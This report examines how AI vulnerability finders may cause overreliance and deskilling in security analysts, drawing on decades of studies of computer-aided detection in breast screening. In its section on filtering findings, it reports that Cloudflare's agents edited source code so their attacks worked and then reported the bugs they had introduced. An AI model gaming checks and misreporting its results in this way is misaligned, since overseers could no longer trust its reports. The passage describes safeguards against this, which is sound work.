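# Deskilling and Overreliance Among Security Analysts Who Use AI Vulnerability Finders

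## What vulnerability finders do and what analysts do with them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's owner meant to prevent, such as reading another customer's records or taking control of the machine. Security analysts find and confirm these flaws. Some audit source code, some are penetration testers who attack a system with its owner's permission, and some review changes before a company ships them. In 2026 AI systems began to do a large part of the searching. These systems, called vulnerability finders, examine software and report suspected security flaws, with or without a working demonstration. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a single AI model found 271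 of those.

Finders also miss some real vulnerabilities. These tool-missed flaws stay in the program unless a person catches them, and people may catch fewer of them for two reasons. When the tool reports nothing, an analyst may assume the code is sound and search less carefully. Or, after a few years of leaving the search to the tool, the analyst may have lost the skill to find flaws, and would do worse than before even with the tool switched off.

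### A missing check, and how an analyst finds it

A web shop might store invoices by number. When a customer asks for invoice 1042, the program checks that the customer is logged in and sends the invoice. It doesn't check that the invoice belongs to that customer, so anyone with an account can read other people's invoices by changing the number in the request. The program doesn't crash, and no single line of its code is wrong. To notice the missing check, a person has to know that the shop meant customers to see only their own invoices.

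An analyst who audits this program starts by mapping where requests come in, which data is sensitive, and which parts trust which. The analyst then forms suspicions about possible flaws. In interviews for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), security testers described reading a system's requests and responses for anything that did not fit their mental picture of how it should behave. They attributed this intuition to experience from earlier tests, hacking competitions or years spent building similar software. It is the hardest part of the job to write down, so it seems the most likely to suffer from disuse.

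Suspicions are easy to produce and most are wrong, so the analyst tests each one, here by logging in as one customer and requesting another's invoice. If the invoice arrives, the flaw is real, and the analyst then judges how severe it is. Mozilla's scale, for example, gives its top ratings to flaws that an attacker can trigger through ordinary browsing, a middle rating to those that need unusual steps from the victim, and its lowest to annoyances such as a harmless crash. Finally, the analyst writes a report. In *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them*, Sims lists what it should contain, including the exact steps that reproduce the behaviour, what the attacker must control, which security boundary the attack crosses, and what harm the tester demonstrated rather than imagined.

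### Inside a vulnerability finder

Programs that search for flaws are decades old. Rule-based scanners look for patterns written in advance. The most common form, static application security testing (SAST), reads code without running it, follows outside input through the program, and raises an alarm if that input reaches a dangerous operation without passing through a cleaning step. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) describes a program that checks a web address against a list of permitted sites, decodes the address, and then sends the visitor there. An attacker may be able to write an address that passes the check but decodes into something else. A scanner can detect the check but usually cannot determine whether it still holds after the decoding. Scanners miss the invoice flaw because the input never reaches an operation that the rules mark as dangerous.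 OpenAI sells a competing product, but these limits follow from how such scanners work, and OpenAI still recommends them for catching known patterns at scale.

Current vulnerability finders use a language model that can run programs as well as read them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple one built at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers put a project's source code in a container cut off from the internet and give the model a paragraph of instructions that amounts to asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rates how likely each file is to contain an interesting bug, from 1 (such as a file of constants) to 5 (such as a file that handles raw internet data or user logins). Separate copies of the model then examine one file each, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy reads the code, proposes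 a flaw, runs the program to check whether the flaw is real, and repeats these steps as needed. It then either states that it found no bug or writes a report that includes a demonstration attack. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

Larger systems split the work into stages. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes an eight-stage pipeline at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. The first agents (an agent is a copy of a model with tools and a task) map the code and write down who might attack it and how. Others search for one class of attack at a time, and a later stage creates new searches for areas that the first pass covered thinly. Even so, a single run of an early version found only about half the bugs that repeated runs found, and those tended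 to be the simpler ones.

Most candidates are false, so filtering is as important as searching. Cloudflare found agents editing the source code to make their own attacks work, then reporting the bugs they had introduced. It therefore requires a test that succeeds against the unmodified code, and it passes each finding to a separate agent whose only task is to disprove it. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a similar procedure that eliminated about 79% of some 171 candidates before disclosure. Agreement among models was weak evidence. Ten reviewing agents unanimously endorsed a serious weakness in the encryption library OpenSSL that did not exist, and the mistake was discovered only when another agent compiled the library and ran a test. Reviewing agents also unanimously rejected a flaw in the colour-management library lcms2 that later proved real.

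A vulnerability finder's output looks much like an analyst's own report. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Claude Security, a commercial finder, returns each finding with a category from a public catalogue of weaknesses, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. A person must approve every fix before it is applied.

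### Where the analyst enters

People guide the search at the start. The finder in OpenAI's *Codex Security* works from a threat model, which describes what an attacker could reach and what is worth protecting. Users can adjust its scope and assumptions. Mozilla uses both human judgement and automated signals to choose which files and functions the system examines.

Confirming reports takes far more time. Cloudflare's triage system held 13,841 findings across 145 code repositories in June 2026. Software does much of the sorting there, but smaller projects have less help. Stenberg (2026), who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that good reports take longer than bad ones. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, guidance from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, Czarniak (2026) expects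 the engineer's main job to shift from hunting for flaws to auditing the proofs a model generates.

It is hard to tell from outside how much human review adds. Carlini and colleagues hired security contractors to check 198 of their model's reports, and the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The model may be accurate, or the contractors may have deferred to it. Only a test in which reviewers rate the flaws before seeing the model's rating could separate these explanations.

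The remaining task is to search for flaws the finder missed. Mozilla's security team still attacks Firefox every day by manual inspection and by fuzzing, which feeds a program vast numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Somebody has to answer a report that arrives with a file name and a severity rating, but nothing in a finder's output prompts anyone to look for a flaw it missed. Czarniak warns that a team busy filtering false alarms can develop a false sense of security, since a model may pass over an unfamiliar kind of flaw "in silence".

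OpenAI keeps scanner results away from its own vulnerability finder because a search that starts from a list of findings tends to stay where the earlier tool has already looked, and to shift from investigating the code to confirming or dismissing the findings. An analyst who reads a finder's report before reading the code runs the same risk.

### Computer-aided detection as a precedent

Radiologists have worked this way since around the turn of the century. In breast screening, a trained reader examines X-ray images called mammograms and decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on the image for the reader to look at. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) describes one such tool, which was meant to draw attention to features that a tired or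 distracted reader might overlook and leave the decision to the reader. The tool's makers emphatically told users not to ignore the unmarked parts of an image.

Strigini and colleagues distinguish two ways of using the tool. The reader can examine the films alone, form a view, and only then turn on the marks and look again. Or the reader can look at the films and marks together, which is quicker but lets the marks influence everything that follows. The tool's designers intended the first procedure, but nothing in the set-up enforced it, and Strigini and colleagues suspected that readers would drift into the second, perhaps without noticing.

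Breast cancer screening with computer-aided detection is the closest long-studied parallel to the analyst's work. In both, an expert searches a large amount of mostly sound material for a rare target (fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer), with help from a detector that raises false alarms and misses real cases. The experts also miss things. Strigini and colleagues estimate that readers' chance of missing a cancer may be well over 10%, and human auditors have for decades overlooked flaws in the code that finders now search. Researchers have spent more than twenty years measuring how cancer detectors affect the people who use them, often through reader studies, in which several people judge the same cases with and without the tool.

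A CAD mark is only a suggestion, while a vulnerability finder can often attach a demonstration that anyone can rerun. The demonstration gives analysts more protection against false reports than radiologists ever had, but it doesn't protect them against misses, because the tool can't demonstrate a flaw it did not find.

### Counting hits and misses

Sensitivity and specificity measure the accuracy of any detector, human or machine. Sensitivity is the share of real cancers or software flaws that it detects. Specificity is the share of healthy cases or sound code that it correctly passes.

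Suppose an experimenter plants a known vulnerability in each of 20 of a program's 1,000 functions (self-contained blocks of code). These planted flaws allow exact scoring. An analyst then audits the program with a finder's output at hand. The counts are invented.

| Functions | Number | Analyst reports a flaw | Analyst passes the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, tool flagged it | 16 | 15 | 1 |
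| Flawed, tool silent | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Sound, tool flagged it | 49 | 5 | 44 |
| Sound, tool silent | 931 | 9 | 922 |

The tool flagged 16 of the 20 flaws, a sensitivity of 80%, and passed 931 of the 980 sound functions, a specificity of 95%. The analyst also found 16 of the 20 flaws, including one of the four the tool missed.

An omission error is a real target that a person misses because the tool did not flag it. The table alone cannot show how many of the three misses qualify, because the analyst might have missed those flaws anyway. Counting them requires a comparison with unaided performance, which is how well people detect targets without tool output. If equally skilled analysts without the tool find 12 of the 20 flaws on average, including two of the four in the second row, they miss the other two, so the tool accounts for one of the analyst's three misses. A commission error is the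 acceptance of a wrong suggestion from the tool. The analyst accepted five, but if unaided colleagues would have reported one of those functions anyway, the tool accounts for four. Psychologists attribute both errors to automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over other evidence, which makes certain mistakes more common with the tool than without it.

In this example, the tool raised the total number of flaws found from 12 to 16 but reduced the number found among those it missed from two to one. The tool is a success if measured only by the total.

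### When relying on a tool is sensible

Before the finder ran, a function picked at random had a 2% chance of holding a flaw. Write *p* for that starting chance, *Se* for the tool's sensitivity and *Sp* for its specificity. After the tool has stayed silent, the chance is

*p*(1 − *Se*) / [*p*(1 − *Se*) + (1 − *p*)*Sp*]

which here comes to 4 in 935, or about 0.4%. An analyst with a week to spend should give such functions less time than the flagged ones, and makes no mistake in doing so even if one of them later turns out to be flawed. Overreliance means giving a tool's output, or its silence, more weight than its accuracy warrants.

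Judging how far to trust a tool is harder for code than the formula suggests. If the tool had found only ten of the 20 flaws, the chance of a flaw in code it didn't flag would be about 1.1%, more than twice the earlier figure, and the analyst should search more thoroughly. But Cloudflare declines to state a false-negative rate for its system, saying that nobody has a complete list of the real bugs in any codebase. Repeated runs of the system keep finding new ones. Analysts therefore have to decide how much to trust a tool that reports nothing, without knowing how often it misses bugs.

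### Overreliance, deskilling and skill never acquired

Overreliance occurs while the tool is in use. An analyst who skims code the finder hasn't flagged may still search as well as ever with the finder switched off, so a change in procedure might be enough to fix the problem.

Deskilling is a decline in a person's unaided performance caused by earlier use of a tool. It shows only when the person works without the tool. To detect it, a researcher needs to know how well the person performed before using the tool, and preferably how similar people performed over the same period without it. Sims reports that experienced testers worry about getting "rusty" when a model writes every first draft and explains every crash. This is a practitioner's opinion, and Sims offers no measurements.

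Other people never had the skill. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find, in six hours, a critical flaw in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack one evening and had a working one by morning. Neither Otto nor the engineers lost any skill, and the flaws they found were real. But a junior analyst who spends the first years of a career working this way may never develop the intuition that testers credit to experience. Sims wants juniors to learn the fundamentals by hand first.

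If a company switches the finder off for a day and its analysts miss most of the planted flaws, it cannot tell from that test alone whether they have forgotten how to search or never learned. It needs to know which before it can choose between refresher practice and basic training.

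## Detection software in breast screening

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998, after promising tests on selected sets of images. Few clinics used it until 2002, when Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay more for readings that included it. By 2008 radiologists were reading 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms with CAD. The early tests had shown that the software could mark cancers, but they had not shown how radiologists in ordinary clinics would use the marks.

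In working clinics, the gains from CAD shrank in later studies, and the biggest studies tended to show the smallest gains. Robert Nishikawa, who studied medical imaging at the University of Chicago, traced the decline in a lecture reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2011). In 2001, Freer and colleagues credited CAD with about 20% more cancers found among nearly 13,000 women. In 2004, Gur and colleagues found 1.7% more cancers with CAD in a much larger study.

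### What happened when clinics adopted CAD

Fenton and colleagues (2007) followed 43 screening facilities in three US states from 1998 to 2002. They had 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women and used cancer registries to learn which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. Seven facilities adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) during those years, so the researchers could compare the same facilities before and after adoption.

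| Seven facilities that adopted CAD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| In-situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

The clearest change was a rise in false alarms. Specificity fell by three percentage points, which means about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. Doctors also performed about 20% more biopsies, in which they remove a piece of tissue for testing. Both changes are very unlikely to be due to chance. The number of cancers found barely changed. Sensitivity may have risen, but only 156 women in the CAD period had cancer, so the true figure could be anywhere from 77% to 89%.

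A radiologist who recalls more women will catch more cancers without reading mammograms any better, so Fenton and colleagues also estimated how often a radiologist would rate an image with cancer as more suspicious than one without, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After adjustment for differences among patients, radiologists and facilities, the figure was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it. Radiologists who used CAD were worse at distinguishing images with cancer from those without, and were also more likely to recall women.

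The share of detected cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the cancer cells remain inside the milk ducts, also rose from 28% before CAD to 37% after. The software tended to mark calcifications, the specks of calcium that often accompany this condition. In-situ cancer is less dangerous than invasive cancer and some cases never spread, so finding more of it may not help patients. The drop in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

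CAD software of that era put up to four marks on an average mammogram, and radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for each one that pointed to a cancer. They dismissed almost all the false marks, but there were so many that even a low rate of commission errors led to many false alarms. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD caused about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer it helped to find.

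Fenton and colleagues (2011) then examined 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which had adopted CAD. According to Health Imaging's *JNCI*, a trade-press summary of the study, specificity at those 25 fell from 91.9% to 91.4%. It rose from 91.1% to 91.3% over roughly the same years at facilities that never adopted CAD, so a general decline in American mammogram reading can't explain the drop. The adopting facilities found fewer invasive cancers after they began using CAD than before. Fenton and colleagues concluded that CAD had a limited effect on finding invasive cancer, but acknowledged that their study could have missed a small benefit.

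Digital images were replacing film by then, so the earlier evidence on CAD might have been out of date. Lehman and colleagues (2015) therefore used only digital mammograms, taken from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists had read 495,818 of them with CAD and 129,807 without. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was almost the same, at 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way, so CAD had not brought the hoped-for increase in detection. It also no longer led to extra false alarms, perhaps because the software had improved or because radiologists had learned to dismiss its marks.

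Lehman and colleagues also looked at the 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. The radiologists' sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. With CAD, they found about 5 cancers for each one they missed, compared with about 8.6 without it, which gives an odds ratio of 0.58. After adjustment for differences among the patients, the odds ratio was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). CAD was associated with roughly half the odds of finding a cancer that was there, though the data are also compatible with almost no loss.

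This is the most worrying number in the older literature, but it rests on fewer cases than readers might expect from the study's size. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall rate. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because the comparison covers only a subgroup of their data.

### Why comparisons between clinics can mislead

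None of these studies assigned CAD at random, so the women, clinics or radiologists may have differed in ways unrelated to the software. One such difference was the time since a woman's last mammogram. In the 2007 study, radiologists caught 77% of cancers in women screened about a year earlier and 88% in women who had waited more than two years, probably because a cancer that has had longer to grow is easier to see. In Lehman and colleagues' data, 73% of the mammograms read with CAD came from women on a yearly schedule, compared with 58% of those read without it. This difference alone would have made CAD look worse. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for the time between mammograms, age and ethnicity, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded. For example, radiologists might have used CAD more often for images they found difficult.

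Clinics that adopt a tool may also have been unusual beforehand. In the 2007 study, the seven facilities that adopted CAD started with fewer false alarms than the other 36, so some rise towards the average was likely even without it. But their false alarms rose well past the average, and they ended with more than the facilities without CAD.

Yee's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* collects further objections from specialists. Only 7% of the mammograms in the 2007 study involved CAD, and different radiologists read with and without it. The 2011 study relied on data at least five years old. A 2008 review of 231,221 mammograms by the radiologist Matthew Gromet had found higher sensitivity with CAD and only a small rise in recalls. Lehman and colleagues compared the same radiologists with and without CAD, which answers the objection about different readers, and used digital images,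 which partly answers the objection about old data.

Many CAD studies counted the cancers found before and after the software arrived. Nishikawa argued that this count would hardly change even if CAD worked, and his criticism would apply even to clinics with identical patients and staff. In his example, 100 new cancers appear each year. Radiologists miss 20% of them without CAD and 10% with it, and they always find a missed cancer at the next year's screening.

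| | New cancers | Left from last year | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any year before CAD | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 100 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| Later years with CAD | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

In this example, CAD halves the number of missed cancers, but the number found rises for only one year, because after that fewer cancers missed in earlier years remain to be found. CAD still finds ten cancers a year one year sooner, which could matter a great deal to the patients. The nearly equal detection rates in the 2007 study, 4.15 and 4.20 per 1,000, are therefore weak evidence that CAD failed. Nishikawa recommended comparing the size and stage of the cancers instead.

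In 2011, Fenton and colleagues found that the cancers radiologists detected with CAD were no smaller, no earlier in stage and no less likely to have reached the lymph nodes than those found without it. Nishikawa's arithmetic does not account for the extra false alarms, but it does weaken the sensitivity figures somewhat. Lehman and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if it was found within twelve months and before the next screening. A cancer that a radiologist overlooked and the next yearly mammogram revealed did not count as a miss, so their figures leave out the benefit of finding such a cancer a year earlier with CAD.

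Nishikawa preferred studies in which a radiologist records a reading without CAD, then turns on the marks and records another for the same patient. Across seven of these studies, CAD raised sensitivity by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%, in relative terms. The designers of Strigini and colleagues' tool intended it to be used this way, but studies that follow this procedure can overstate the software's benefit. A radiologist who expects marks may skim on the first reading. If the radiologist misses a cancer by skimming and a mark then reveals it, the detection counts as a benefit of CAD. If the software misses that cancer too, neither reading finds it and the results show no harm from CAD, even though a careful reader working alone might have found it.

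Nishikawa acknowledged that skimming could inflate the results. He added that the bias could also run the other way, because radiologists who know that colleagues will read the study may take unusual care on the first reading. He praised Gilbert and colleagues for a partial remedy for skimming. Their software gave no output in a small fraction of cases, and the radiologists knew this, so they could not count on a second chance.

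### A randomised trial of modern AI support

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Random assignment of so many women leaves only small, chance differences between the two groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in sensitivity held across ages and levels of breast density. In extremely dense breasts, where cancers are hard to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

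These sensitivities are lower than the American ones, but that does not mean Swedish radiologists or their software are worse. American radiologists recalled around 9% of women, while *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports interim recall rates of about 2% in MASAI. Readers who recall more women catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms. MASAI also counted cancers that surfaced over a longer period after screening. Because of these differences, it is more useful to compare the two groups within the trial.

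The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. It was designed to test whether AI support could replace standard screening without raising the rate by more than 20%, and the 18% upper limit is narrowly within that margin.

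A screening programme can find more cancers without helping anyone if the additional ones would never have caused trouble. Sensitivity would still rise, so the rate of interval cancers matters too. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. If the interval-cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, those extra detections would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from additional cancers found at screening, and a smaller part from fewer interval cancers. The panel still considers the benefit real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. MASAI's gain in sensitivity was also in invasive rather than in-situ cancer, the reverse of what the 2007 study suggested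 about CAD.

Nishikawa's arithmetic also applies to the detection rates. The women in MASAI came from a programme that had previously screened without AI, so the AI group included women with older cancers that earlier screening had missed. Part of the 29% rise in detection may therefore disappear in later rounds, even if the software works just as well.

### How the Swedish workflow differed from old CAD

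In the American studies, CAD added marks to images that one radiologist would usually have read anyway. Swedish screening normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, a neural network called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. This rule cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Transpara also offered them detection support, as CAD had done.

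MASAI thus tested the software and the allocation of radiologists together. The software may have pointed out cancers that radiologists would have overlooked, or its scores may have helped by sending the second radiologist to the images where a second look was most useful. MASAI had better software, a different allocation of radiologists and a different baseline from the American CAD studies, and it cannot show how much each contributed. It also compares AI support with two radiologists, so it does not measure the software's effect on a radiologist who would otherwise have worked alone. The same limit applies to *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British trial of old CAD in 31,057 women, which tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers.

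Some cancers get less attention under the scoring rule. *Performance across different versions* also tested the version of Transpara that MASAI used on past examinations. It gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found and to 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, one radiologist instead of two would read the images of the remaining 13% of screen-detected cancers, using software that had rated those images as less suspicious. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, but the share for interval cancers was almost unchanged at 44.5%.

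Radiologists can also use such software without letting it guide their search. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement was found to be superior to conventional reading. It takes more labour than MASAI's, but a lack of flags from the software cannot make the two radiologists search less carefully, because they don't know about it.

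### What an average can hide

Suppose 100 women have cancer and the software flags 80 of them. Without the software, radiologists find 62 of those 80 cancers and 12 of the other 20, for a total of 74. With the software, they find 80. They might have found 68 of the flagged cancers and the same 12 others, in which case the software helped and did no harm. Or they might have found 74 of the flagged cancers and only 6 of the others, missing six they would have found without the software because it did not flag them. The split is invented, but the totals are close to MASAI's sensitivities, and totals alone cannot show which case occurred in a trial.

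Lehman and colleagues' flat average is just as ambiguous. It could mean that radiologists ignored CAD, or that they found more of the cancers it marked but missed about as many more that it left unmarked. The radiologist Wendie Berg suspected something like the second explanation after the 2011 study. "We may be getting complacent as CAD has gotten better," Berg told Yee, suggesting that radiologists had stopped following up subtle masses as they should. CAD was known to be weaker on masses than on calcifications, so radiologists needed to look hardest for masses. This was one specialist's guess about colleagues, and the 2011 data could not test it.

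Gommers and colleagues break sensitivity down by age, breast density and type of cancer, but not by the software's score. Even that breakdown would not isolate overreliance, because low-scoring images also had one reader instead of two, and a lone radiologist would miss more cancers with or without overreliance. MASAI's results also can't show whether radiologists would read worse if the software were later taken away. To isolate overreliance, researchers need to take images that they already know the software gets wrong and compare how radiologists read them with and without its output.

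## What readers do when the software is wrong

A group at City University in London published a comparison of this kind in 2004, though that wasn't their aim. They were modelling how a radiologist and a CAD program fail together, and they needed to know how often readers miss a cancer that the software has also missed. The obvious data came from a British trial in which 50 screening readers judged 180 sets of mammograms, once with CAD and once without. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) reports that CAD made no significant difference to either measure. However, the software had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, which was too few for the model.

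### Cancers the software left unmarked

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore assembled 60 new cases from the software maker's archive. Thirty of the women had cancer, and CAD had missed 20 of the cancers. It had marked nothing on nine of those 20 films and only areas away from the cancer on the other eleven. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with CAD's output in front of them. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with an average of 76% with CAD in the trial. The new cancers might have been harder to see, so the researchers gave the same films, without CAD, to 19 other readers.

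| Share of correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers recalled nearly half of the cancers on unmarked films when they worked without CAD, and about a fifth when they used it. The differences for unmarked and wrongly marked cancers are too large to attribute to chance, but the nine-point difference for correctly marked cancers could be chance.

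Some of these cancers were probably invisible to anyone. Six senior readers reviewed the films knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers excluded six cancers after hearing from them. Readers recalled 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

The two groups were different people, and the researchers could not assign readers at random because they added the second study later. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. Alberdi and colleagues considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, but their results leave room for doubt. Readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including healthy women. Either CAD made readers more reluctant to recall, or those readers were more reluctant to begin with. If they were already more reluctant, part of the 25-point gap has nothing to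 do with the software.

The gap for correctly marked cancers gives a rough idea of how large that part might be. Odds are a better basis for comparison than percentage points when one figure is near 90% and another near 50%. With CAD, the odds of a correct decision were about 50% lower for correctly marked cancers, 40% lower for wrongly marked ones and two-thirds lower for unmarked ones. The difference is still largest for unmarked cancers, but by a smaller margin than the raw percentages suggest.

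The readers also had reason to expect better software. It missed two-thirds of the cancers in this test, against roughly 30% in the trial, and the researchers deliberately hid the change. Ten of the 20 readers later returned a questionnaire. Four of them thought CAD had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because there were fewer distracting ones.

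A study by Stephen Taplin and colleagues avoids the problem of comparing unlike groups. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that 19 radiologists read the same 341 mammograms twice, six months apart, once with CAD and once without. For cancers diagnosed within a year, overall sensitivity barely changed, from 63.2% without CAD to 62% with it. Sensitivity rose from 82.7% to 83.1% for cancers the software had marked, but fell from 37.4% to 30.1% for those it hadn't. The difference in CAD's effect on marked and unmarked cancers was statistically significant, and nearly all of it came from the drop for unmarked ones.

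Taplin's seven points are probably a better estimate of the harm from old CAD than Alberdi's 25, because the same people in Taplin's study read mammograms both with and without CAD. The researchers also chose the mammograms by when the cancer appeared and didn't deliberately include extra cases that the software got wrong.

### The same test with modern AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British screening programme, half of whom had at least 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases alone while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with Lunit, a commercial AI system that outlines suspicious regions and gives each a score up to 100. It displayed only regions that scored 10 or more. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on 28 of them, missing 14 cancers and raising 14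 false alarms.

The AI missed 14 cancers. A typical reader caught about ten of them when working alone and five or six when using the AI, a drop in median sensitivity from 71% to 39%.

Less expectedly, readers made fewer mistakes with the AI on the images where it had raised a false alarm. Their median specificity on those 14 healthy women rose from 21% to 39%. The images misled people too, since a typical reader working alone recalled nearly 80% of the women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one case, in which the AI outlined three regions in a healthy woman's breasts and scored them 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something for recall when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI. The readers may have taken the low scores to mean the regions were harmless. If so, a mark with a low score can reassure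 a reader much as no mark would.

All ten readers did the unaided round first, so the effect of the AI is mixed up with anything else that changed over the six weeks. The two main results were fewer recalls of women with cancer and fewer recalls of healthy women. Readers who had simply become more reluctant to recall by the second round would have produced both. The eye tracking offers some evidence against this. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' eye movements changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, and a general drift between rounds should have affected the other cases too. It would have been better to have half the readers start with the AI. Taylor and colleagues had randomised the order in their trial twenty years earlier.

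The test set also differed greatly from ordinary screening. Forty of the 60 women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in a clinic, and the AI missed 35% of the cancers. This makes it hard to tell how much sensitivity would fall in a clinic, though it doesn't explain the fall in the study, because the readers judged the same images in both rounds. Reliance could well be stronger in a clinic, since a reader who sees hundreds of unmarked mammograms without a cancer learns that a lack of marks is nearly always right. But people also miss more targets when targets are rare, as Jeremy Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard, pointed out in an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Unaided readers in a clinic might therefore catch well under 71% of such cancers, which would leave fewer that they could miss because of the AI.

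The more of the software's misses readers would catch on their own, the more they can lose by relying on it. A useful measure of the loss is therefore the share of those catches that they no longer make.

| Study | Found without the tool | Found with the tool | Share of catches lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues, unmarked cancers | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| Taplin and colleagues, unmarked cancers | 37.4% | 30.1% | 20% |
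| Taib and colleagues, AI-missed cancers | 71% | 39% | 45% |

The two studies with the larger losses are also the two whose researchers filled the test set with cases the software got wrong. Both studies are small, and *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, is right to conclude that such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. Still, readers found fewer of the cancers that the software missed in all three studies, which used different readers, different films and software more than twenty years apart.

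### Where readers look

Taib and colleagues also measured how often the readers' eyes paused and for how long. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.47 pauses per second when working alone and 0.44 with the AI. On the false alarms, the average pause lasted 0.56 seconds when they worked alone and 0.54 with the AI. Both differences are statistically significant but small.

A Dutch study measured the same kind of change in readers whose performance improved. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the radiologists got better at telling cancers from healthy images, improving from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They looked directly at 9.5% of the breast's area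 instead of 11.1%, and at the part that contained the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Total reading time stayed about the same. Gommers suggested in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low scores from the AI reassured the radiologists and let them move quickly through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look.

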